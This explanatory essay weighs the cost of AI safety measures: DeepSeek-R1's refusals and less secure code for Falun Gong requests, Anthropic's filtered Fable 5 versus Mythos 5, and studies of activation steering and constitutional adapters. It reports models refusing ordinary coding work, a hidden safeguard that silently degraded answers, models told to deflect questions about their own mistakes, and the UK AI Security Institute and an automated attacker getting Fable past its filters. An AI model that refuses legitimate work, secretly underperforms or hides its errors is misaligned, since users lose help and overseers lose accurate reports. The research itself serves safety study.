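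DeepSeek-R1 refused outright 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Its chain of thought often contained a detailed plan for the program, and sometimes a remark that helping the group might be against policy, but the answer was a one-sentence refusal. The model could evidently do much of the work, so these refusals do not indicate missing ability. The insecure code is more troubling for users than the refusals, because nothing in the reply warns them that the code is less secure than usual.

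### What might explain the insecure code

Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek trained its model to comply and that the model learned negative associations with certain groups as a side effect. The model's insecure code would then be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject causes bad behaviour elsewhere. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught the model to write insecure code, but acknowledges that it lacks the information to establish a cause.

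Ordinary safety training might also explain the insecure code, by making a model reluctant to help any group that it associates with conflict, and therefore careless. CrowdStrike's list of endings included "run by the Islamic State", and if the code was just as insecure with that ending, political censorship would be a less convincing explanation. The effect could also come from pretraining, if the words in the endings tend to appear near poor code or in text unrelated to professional programming.

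CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and found largely the same pattern, often in a more extreme form. Meta had pretrained that model, so DeepSeek's own pretraining text can't fully explain the pattern unless its effects passed through R1's answers. Both models were tested in the same study with the same tasks and judge, so the second result is not an independent replication.

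Censorship training is therefore a suspected but unproven cause of the insecure code. The refusals are better evidence of political training than the security flaws are, because the model's chain of thought mentioned that the group was a sensitive topic. To test the cause of the flaws, researchers would need to compare copies of one model trained with and without the political material. Running CrowdStrike's prompts on the base model behind R1 would also help, since a gap already present there could not have come from later training.

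### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, and the weights are identical. Fable has additional filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of advanced AI, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers.

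The cybersecurity filter works in two stages. First, a small detector reads the model's activations during every conversation, without changing them. If it detects something suspicious, a separate language model helps decide whether to block the conversation. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to the older Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get an error message that gives the reason by default, but they can choose to have Opus answer instead.

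Comparing the two forms isolates the effect of the added filters, but not of refusal training, which both received. Mythos still handles 97% of harmful requests safely without the added filters. The table compares the two forms with Opus 4.8 on programming tests and on OSWorld, which tests computer use.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
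| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

On the first three tests, the filters lowered scores by at most half a point. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical tasks at a computer's command line, Fable lost 3.7 points. The filters interrupted 20.9% of its attempts, and Opus finished those tasks. Opus scores 5.3 points below Mythos on the whole test, so if the interrupted tasks had been typical, handing a fifth of all attempts to Opus would have lowered the score by only about 1.1 points. Opus may be particularly weak on the tasks that set off the filters, or changing models halfway through may hurt performance. With 445 attempts per model, chance could also explain part of the difference.

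Interruptions by the filters reduce performance most in security work. Without safeguards, Mythos produced a working exploit for known flaws in the Firefox browser in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a flaw from a description, with Mythos scoring 83.8% and Opus 78.1%. Anthropic did not publish separate Fable scores for these tests. The filters fired so consistently that it expects Fable to perform almost exactly like Opus. On another security test, the filters stopped 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

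The filters block some legitimate work. A company defending its own software may need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and the filters deliberately block such dual-use work. Anthropic therefore would not count this as a false positive, a term it uses only when a filter blocks something it was never meant to block. It directs security professionals to Opus 4.8 through a verification programme. The filters also block some tasks that are not obviously about security. Anthropic reported no Fable score on ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the filters block that kind of task.

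Biologists face a similar loss if a filter sends their work to Opus instead of Mythos. On finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols, Mythos scored 66.7% and Opus 59.6%. On the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a test of biological research, they scored 46.1% and 40%. These differences roughly indicate how much help a rerouted user loses, but not how often filters reroute people with legitimate projects.

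Interruptions seem to be uncommon across all users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus. It also describes the filters as quite sensitive, judging by examples users had posted online. Sensitive filters can still interrupt few sessions overall because many users never mention biology or security. Anthropic acknowledged that it had prioritized wide coverage over precision to launch sooner. By September, it had reduced false positives in Fable 5.1 and allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but expected to keep blocking some harmless work.

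In return, the filters suppressed harmful output strongly but not completely. An automated attacker got Fable to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. However, the UK AI Security Institute found a way to get Fable to answer single questions about hacking within a few hours, and later got it to carry out several steps of some attacks.

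The main drawback of Fable's filters appears to be that they block or reroute some requests. They leave the model's ability intact, but users lose access to it on certain subjects.

Anthropic first tried a different safeguard against the use of Fable to develop competing models. It reduced the model's capabilities as it ran, without telling the user, instead of sending these requests to Opus. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic soon replaced the hidden safeguard with the same visible switch to Opus that it used for biology and security. Researchers who see that notice can use another tool, whereas under the hidden safeguard they might have blamed the model's worse performance on their code or experiment.

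## Activation steering as a gentler method

Activation steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so a developer can weaken it, switch it off or apply it to only part of a text. These are good reasons to expect it to do less damage than refusal training, but the results are mixed. The most selective methods lowered scores on tests of general ability only slightly, though some of them also suppressed less harmful output. Other methods that act on activations caused large losses.

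### How a steering vector works

Developers compute a steering vector from pairs of examples that differ in the behaviour they want to change. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) took 100 ordinary instructions and followed each with 100 typical openings of a refusal and 100 openings of a helpful answer. In one pair, "Explain dark matter" was followed by "Sorry I can't" in one half and "Sure! Let me" in the other. The researchers recorded the model's activations during these openings and calculated the direction in which the 10,000 pairs varied most. Both halves of a pair contain the same instruction, so the direction should represent refusal rather than the instruction's topic.

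To steer the model, software adds this vector to the activations at one or more layers as the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, α is the strength, and h′ is the activation that the next layer receives. If α is too small, the model behaves as before, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. The incoherence is consistent with the prediction by Wolf and colleagues that the loss grows with the square of α.

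Steering a model along a single direction can be enough to make it refuse. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared one direction with combinations of up to five in two small models. For refusals produced by safety training, one direction worked nearly as well as five. Even five directions did not fully capture other refusals, such as those of a model instructed to decline everything.

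The researchers measured the effect of adding the vector by asking the model 50 harmless questions and counting coherent refusals. A plain refusal vector therefore succeeds on this test by causing over-refusal. To be useful as a safety measure, it has to affect only some inputs.

### Steering only some requests

Lee and colleagues proposed conditional activation steering (CAST), which adds the refusal vector only when a request belongs to a chosen category. The category has a vector of its own, the condition vector. To represent harmful requests, the researchers generated 90 prompts for each of 45 kinds of harm and contrasted these 4,050 prompts with ordinary instructions. The formula gains one term:

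h′ = h + f · αv

The value of f is 1 if the model's activations match the condition closely enough and 0 otherwise. To measure the match, the software compares the activations with the part of them that lies along the condition vector. A search over layers and thresholds finds the setting that best separates the two kinds of prompt. Once a request meets the condition, the software adds the refusal vector for the rest of the answer.

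With the plain refusal vector, a small Qwen model refused to name two countries that use the euro. With the condition added, it answered, but the first country it named was the European Union, which is not a country.

CAST changes nothing when f is 0, so its side effects are limited to requests that meet the condition. Like a separate filter, it could still block the novelist's monologue, though developers can choose narrower conditions. Lee and colleagues' examples include refusing hate speech or adult content, and refusing everything except legal questions.

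### Steering only some tokens

Parts of an answer can be unacceptable even when the request is fine, so in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) decided at each token whether to steer. They had a model answer the same prompts under opposite instructions, such as to be compassionate or dismissive, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets of activations. The classifier provides a direction and a boundary between the sets.

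Each token has a projection ρ, a number that gives its position along this direction. Let m be the boundary and v̂ the direction scaled to length 1. The researchers compared three methods:

- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token: h′ = h + αv. They scaled v so that a strength of 1 equals the distance between the averages of the two sets.
- Target steering moves any token below the boundary to a fixed point s: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m. The point s lies α standard deviations beyond the average for good answers.
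- Mirror steering moves a token below the boundary in proportion to its distance from it: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m. At a strength of 1, the token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below.

Both target and mirror steering leave tokens above the boundary unchanged.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the boundary between dismissive and compassionate text is at 0. Dismissive answers average −2 and compassionate ones +2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Uniform steering at strength 1 adds 4 to every token. Target steering at strength 2 moves low tokens to 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. The model is writing a reply containing the words "pathetic", "Tuesday" and "the".

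| Token (invented example) | Before | Uniform, α = 1 | Target, α = 2 | Mirror, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pathetic" | −3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| "Tuesday" | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| "the" | −0.1 | 3.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

All three methods move the insult across the boundary. Uniform steering also pushes "Tuesday" to 5, far beyond a normal compassionate answer, though it needed no correction. The two selective methods leave it at 1. They differ on "the", a neutral word that falls just below the boundary. Mirror steering moves it by only 0.2, while target steering moves it as far as it would move a mildly cruel word. This difference affected the experimental results.

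### Honesty, compassion and coherence

Herbster and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B, using malicious instructions to make these aligned models misbehave. In the honesty test, they gave the model a job, told it that it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to deflect questions about the mistake. In the compassion test, they instructed the model to be dismissive towards people in distress. They then tested whether steering could restore the normal behaviour with the malicious instruction still in place.

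A model judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion, and separately for coherence. The honesty test used 112 scenarios, and the compassion test used 40 prompts from distressed users. For each method, the researchers chose a layer and strength that gave a high honesty or compassion score and aimed to keep at least 90% of normal coherence. They appear to have chosen these settings on the same prompts they report, which would slightly inflate the scores for all three methods. In each cell below, the first number is the honesty or compassion score and the second is the coherence score.

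| Condition | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good instruction | 93 / 95 | 81 / 94 | 94 / 95 | 83 / 95 |
| Malicious instruction | 24 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 31 / 94 | 20 / 91 |
| Malicious, uniform steering | 75 / 89 | 78 / 87 | 80 / 93 | 71 / 95 |
| Malicious, target steering | 77 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 66 / 92 | 77 / 95 |
| Malicious, mirror steering | 62 / 89 | 71 / 95 | 54 / 93 | 78 / 95 |

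Steering restored most of the lost compassion in both models with little or no loss of coherence, but honesty was harder to restore. Mirror steering recovered 55% of the honesty gap between the malicious and good instructions in Llama and only 37% in Qwen, so the paper's description of the results as "near-aligned" is too generous for this method. One likely reason for the weaker recovery is that honest and dishonest answers overlapped more than compassionate and dismissive ones, which makes it harder to select the right tokens with a fixed boundary.

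The honesty vector also worked outside the scenarios it came from. On MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, it raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 77.1% with uniform steering, 81.2% with target steering and 75.5% with mirror steering.

The honesty vector also reduced misalignment more broadly. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made 40.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Target steering with the honesty vector reduced this to 24.2%, and mirror steering to 20.8%. This wider effect was welcome, but it shows that steering along one direction can change more than one trait.

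### What happened to general ability

The researchers then steered the models during three tests of general ability. MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, was the most sensitive to steering. The table's figures for uniform steering are approximate.

| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU with honesty steering | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Uniform | 69% | 75% |
| Target | 65.8% | 78.3% |
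| Mirror | 78.9% | 82.1% |

Mirror steering with the compassion vector restored four-fifths of the lost compassion with almost no loss of capability. That is a much better tradeoff than uniform steering, which restored slightly more compassion but lowered the MMLU score by about seven points.

The honesty results are less favourable. Target steering lost more than 16 points on MMLU, compared with about 13 for uniform steering, even though both selective methods preserve ability better than uniform steering according to the paper's abstract. Herbster and colleagues found that Llama's activations for neutral text often fall near or below the boundary between honest and dishonest answers. A chemistry exam question is neither honest nor dishonest, but the classifier has to put it on one side. Target steering then moves the neutral tokens all the way to its target, as with "the" in the example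 above.

The chosen strength makes this worse. For honesty, the researchers used α = 36, which places the target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer, measured on averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. On Qwen, the same method and strength lowered performance by only about 0.6 points, so the problem comes from where a particular model represents neutral text, which a developer could check before using the method.

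The other two tests were MT-Bench, which scores conversations, and AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's. Mirror steering kept scores close to normal on both, as did target steering, except with the honesty vector on Llama. Uniform steering lowered Llama's scores on both.

In a further experiment, the malicious instruction was to insult and demean people. Such abuse is closer to the harmful text developers usually want to suppress, and the researchers had not developed their methods on it. On a 100-point scale for freedom from abuse, Llama scored 89.2 normally and 19.6 under the malicious instruction. Uniform steering raised the score to 85.0, target steering to 83.1 and mirror steering to 79.0. Qwen recovered fully with both selective methods.

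On AlpacaEval, a win rate of 50% means no loss of quality. At every strength tested, Llama's win rate stayed between 49% and 53% with mirror steering and between 44% and 51% with target steering. With uniform steering, it was 37% at strength 1 and 6% at strength 3, the strength that had given the score of 85.0.

That collapse probably exaggerates the damage. The researchers measured abuse while steering layer 26 but ran AlpacaEval while steering layer 29, and uniform steering becomes much more destructive in this model a little past layer 26. At layer 26, the answers still scored 90.5 for coherence. The abuse test also includes a malicious instruction for the vector to counteract. AlpacaEval has no such instruction, so the same vector pushes an already polite model well past its normal behaviour.

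Steering hardly affected speed. Llama took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without it. The main practical drawback is that developers first have to search for a suitable layer in each model. The best layers were 26 and 29 of 80 in Llama and 32 of 64 in Qwen.

### Repetition in longer conversations

Most tests of steering use a single question and answer. Herbster and colleagues also ran longer conversations, in which another copy of the model played the user. The honesty conversations lasted five turns and the compassion conversations ten. They counted repeated four-word sequences and reused sentences, defined as sentences very close in meaning to one from an earlier turn.

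All three methods kept the model honest or compassionate throughout. The model repeated itself most under uniform steering, less under target steering, and least under mirror steering. In the honesty conversations, Llama repeated itself about as much under mirror steering as it did unsteered with a good instruction. In the compassion conversations, uniform steering raised the share of four-word sequences that Llama repeated within a single answer from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn, and its answers became less coherent, while mirror steering caused no such rise.

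These figures suggest that steering every token contributes to repeated sentences in comforting replies, which is a small loss of variety. But they compare turns within one conversation, so they don't measure how much outputs vary between conversations. For example, a model with Mirror steering could avoid repetition within a story and still give every novelist the same story.

### Steering and weight changes trained on the same text

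To find out whether steering is gentler than training, researchers need to use both on the same model to produce the same behaviour. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) came close to this in *Constitutional Adapters*. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution, none of which contained a harmful request. Some were conversations in which an assistant gives advice in a difficult situation, and others were stories about an AI character who acts on the constitution's principles.

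They used these documents to train two kinds of small addition to a model. One was a LoRA, a small set of extra weights. The other was a form of steering with a learned gate:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Training sets w, b and v. The gate w·h + b acts as a threshold, since the formula adds nothing when the gate is negative and adds more of the vector v as the gate rises above zero.

Training on 45 million tokens of synthetic text changes a model's style as well as its values. To remove the change in style, the researchers trained a second steer and a second LoRA on documents about a handbook for careful work, which had no ethical content. They then subtracted the effect of the handbook version from that of the constitution version and called the result a constitutional adapter.

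The table shows changes in percentage points from an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B. For comparison, it includes an ordinary refusal vector and a short safety instruction in the prompt. The adapter figures are averages over three training runs.

| Measure | Safety instruction | Refusal vector | Adapter, steering | Adapter, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers prevented, single disguised requests | 21.9 | 24.0 | 23.4 | 30.9 |
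| Harmful answers prevented, long conversations | 4.1 | 7.6 | 29.7 | 30.1 |
| Extra refusals of harmless XSTest questions | 5.3 | 10.1 | 20.8 | 19.3 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | +0.1 | −0.5 | −2.9 | −4.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +0.1 | −0.1 | −4.6 | −2.2 |
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | −1.4 | −1.9 | −7.7 | −20.8 |
| Tool use (BFCL) | −1.4 | −0.9 | −13.1 | −14.3 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison between changing activations and changing weights, because both adapters learned from the same documents with nearly the same training objective. Both adapters prevented about the same number of harmful answers in long conversations and caused about the same over-refusal. The steering version lost 13 fewer points on programming, but it did no less damage to performance on harmless questions and only slightly less to tool use. It also prevented fewer harmful answers to single requests,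 which might explain part of its advantage.

The ordinary refusal vector barely lowered scores on the four ability tests, but it was also much less effective than the adapters in long conversations, where a user leads the model towards a harmful answer step by step. Steering may therefore seem gentler largely because it was compared with a stronger intervention.

Averaged over XSTest and a harder set of harmless prompts, the refusal vector and the two adapters raised refusals by 10 to 18 points. The effect varied widely between training runs. The three steering adapters raised refusals on XSTest by 11, 20 and 32 points, from a starting rate of 5%. Lowet and Kurzeja found that lowering the steering strength, α, reduced false refusals but gave up some protection.

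The handbook versions also serve as a control. With the handbook steer alone, tool-use accuracy fell by 33.4 points, compared with 28.6 for the constitution steer. Since the loss occurs even without the ethical content, the likely cause is the style or format of the synthetic text, just as unfamiliar wording caused much of the safety tax in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Subtracting the handbook steer from the constitution steer cut the loss to 13.1 points.

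The LoRAs gave a different result on programming, where the constitution version lost 24.4 points and the handbook version only 6.6, so the ethical content, or something correlated with it, caused most of the loss. Refusals may account for some of it. LoRAs trained directly on the finished assistant model, instead of on its base version, often refused programming tasks outright. The LoRAs in the table complied more often, but the researchers do not give a separate score for the tasks those LoRAs attempted.

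This comparison doesn't settle whether steering is gentler than refusal training. The LoRA was trained on advice and stories, not refusals, and Lowet and Kurzeja did not compare their adapters with ordinary fine-tuning. The detailed results also come from a model with four billion parameters, and the effects were generally somewhat smaller and less consistent in three other model families.

### A comparison with safety fine-tuning

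Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, compared two safety methods on the same reasoning model, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The first, SafeInfer, steers the model by adding a vector that makes refusals more likely, and also adjusts the choice of each token by subtracting the scores of a second, unsafe model. The second was safety fine-tuning on SafeChain, the set of long safety examples that Huang and colleagues had tested.

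The researchers' own method, SafeRemind, inserts a short safety reminder into the chain of thought when the model becomes very certain of its next token, without directly modifying the activations. The researchers interpret this certainty as a sign that the model has settled on a course and may not change it unprompted.

| Method | Safe answers to harmful requests | Harmless XSTest questions refused | MATH-500 | GPQA |
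|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% | 39.9% |
| SafeInfer | 66.0% | 2.8% | 51.6% | 22.7% |
| SafeChain | 74.0% | 4.0% | 85.0% | 44.9% |
| SafeRemind | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% | 37.4% |

SafeInfer, which leaves the weights unchanged, lowered the model's score by 36.8 points in mathematics and 17.2 in graduate-level science. Over-refusal can't explain these drops, because the model refused none of the problems. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, lowered the mathematics score by only 3.4 points, raised the science score and made the model safer than SafeInfer did.

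The result is stronger evidence against SafeInfer than against steering in general. SafeInfer's developers designed it for models that answer directly. It also subtracts a second model's scores at every token, which could disrupt a long calculation even without a steering vector, and the study did not test the subtraction and the steering vector separately. SafeChain also had an advantage because its examples contain long reasoning, and Kim and colleagues attribute the gain in science to that reasoning.

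Tests of SafeRemind offer better evidence about selective intervention. As with mirror steering, intervening less often preserved more ability. Putting the reminder in the prompt lowered the mathematics score from 88.4% to 63.2%, while always inserting it into the chain of thought gave a score of 79.6%. Inserting it only at moments of high certainty gave 86.2% and caused fewer false refusals than either alternative, but it prevented fewer harmful answers than constant reminders in the chain of thought.

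Reasoning models may also need different steering methods because their chain of thought can partly counteract steering. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in a reasoning model with eight billion parameters.

### When an instruction is enough

A simple instruction may control a model's behaviour as well as a steering vector does. Herbster and colleagues acknowledge that prompting and fine-tuning outperformed steering on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for controlling model behaviour. They attribute much of such gaps to the examples used to obtain the vectors and to the choice of layer. They did not test this explanation, because they did not try to correct the malicious instruction with a second instruction or with fine-tuning.

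For short, single requests, Lowet and Kurzeja's results are closer to those of AxBench. In that setting, a safety instruction of a few sentences prevented nearly as many harmful answers as the refusal vector did, with half as many extra refusals on XSTest and no clear loss of ability.

The researchers placed up to 65,536 tokens from *The Horse in History*, a 1908 book, between the instruction and the request. The instruction's protection weakened as the passage grew, until the model did worse than one that had read the same passage with no instruction. The refusal vector and the adapters acted on every token, so distance did not weaken them in the same way. Steering may therefore be more useful for a novelist's long working session than for a single question, though it would also affect everything the model writes in that session.

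### Steering a fictional villain

Herbster and colleagues, Lowet and Kurzeja, and Kim and colleagues did not score the originality of fiction or the variety of separate answers. Their results are only indirect evidence of how steering would affect a story, and not all of it is encouraging. The Taboo study tested steering on a guessing game.

The malicious instructions in the compassion test are almost the same as those a novelist might give a model to write a cold, contemptuous character. Herbster and colleagues count a warm response to these instructions as a success, but the same response would lose points on Moral RolePlay, the benchmark for portraying villains. Selective steering would not solve this problem. It would leave the description of the lighthouse unchanged, but it would still alter the murderer's contempt, which is exactly the kind of text that falls below the boundary.

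Part of the effect comes from weakening the instruction in the prompt. The table's honesty and compassion scores come from steering every token, including those in the prompt. When the researchers steered only the answer's tokens, Llama's honesty score under uniform steering was 38 instead of 75. Steering the prompt seems to change how strongly the model follows it, which is useful against a malicious instruction but could also make the model follow a writer's directions less closely.

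One experiment comes close to testing a deceitful character. In a simulation of the social game *Among Us*, two impostors have to lie to the rest of the crew to win. Without steering, the crew won 49% of games. Steering the impostors towards honesty made them worse at their role, and the crew won 95% of games with target steering and 80% with mirror steering.

Herbster and colleagues attribute the change to honesty rather than a general loss of skill, arguing that these two methods preserve ability. That reasoning is weak for target steering, which had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points with the same vector. The result for mirror steering is more convincing because it lowered the score by only about three points. If that result carries over to fiction, an honesty vector would make it harder for a model to write a murderer who charms his victims, the kind of character that released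 models already portray poorly.

The condition in CAST could prevent this if it distinguished fiction from real deception or real threats. But the paper's example of a harmful prompt is a request for a story that romanticizes suicide. A developer may well want a model to refuse that request and still write a murderer's monologue. The condition vector would have to separate two pieces of dark fiction by their likely effect on readers, a much finer distinction than the one between harmful prompts and questions about the euro.

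Unlike refusal training, steering lets developers change its strength from one session to the next. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest raising it when a user keeps trying to obtain harmful answers. A developer could also lower it for a novelist without training or storing a second model, but it would be difficult to know which users really are novelists.
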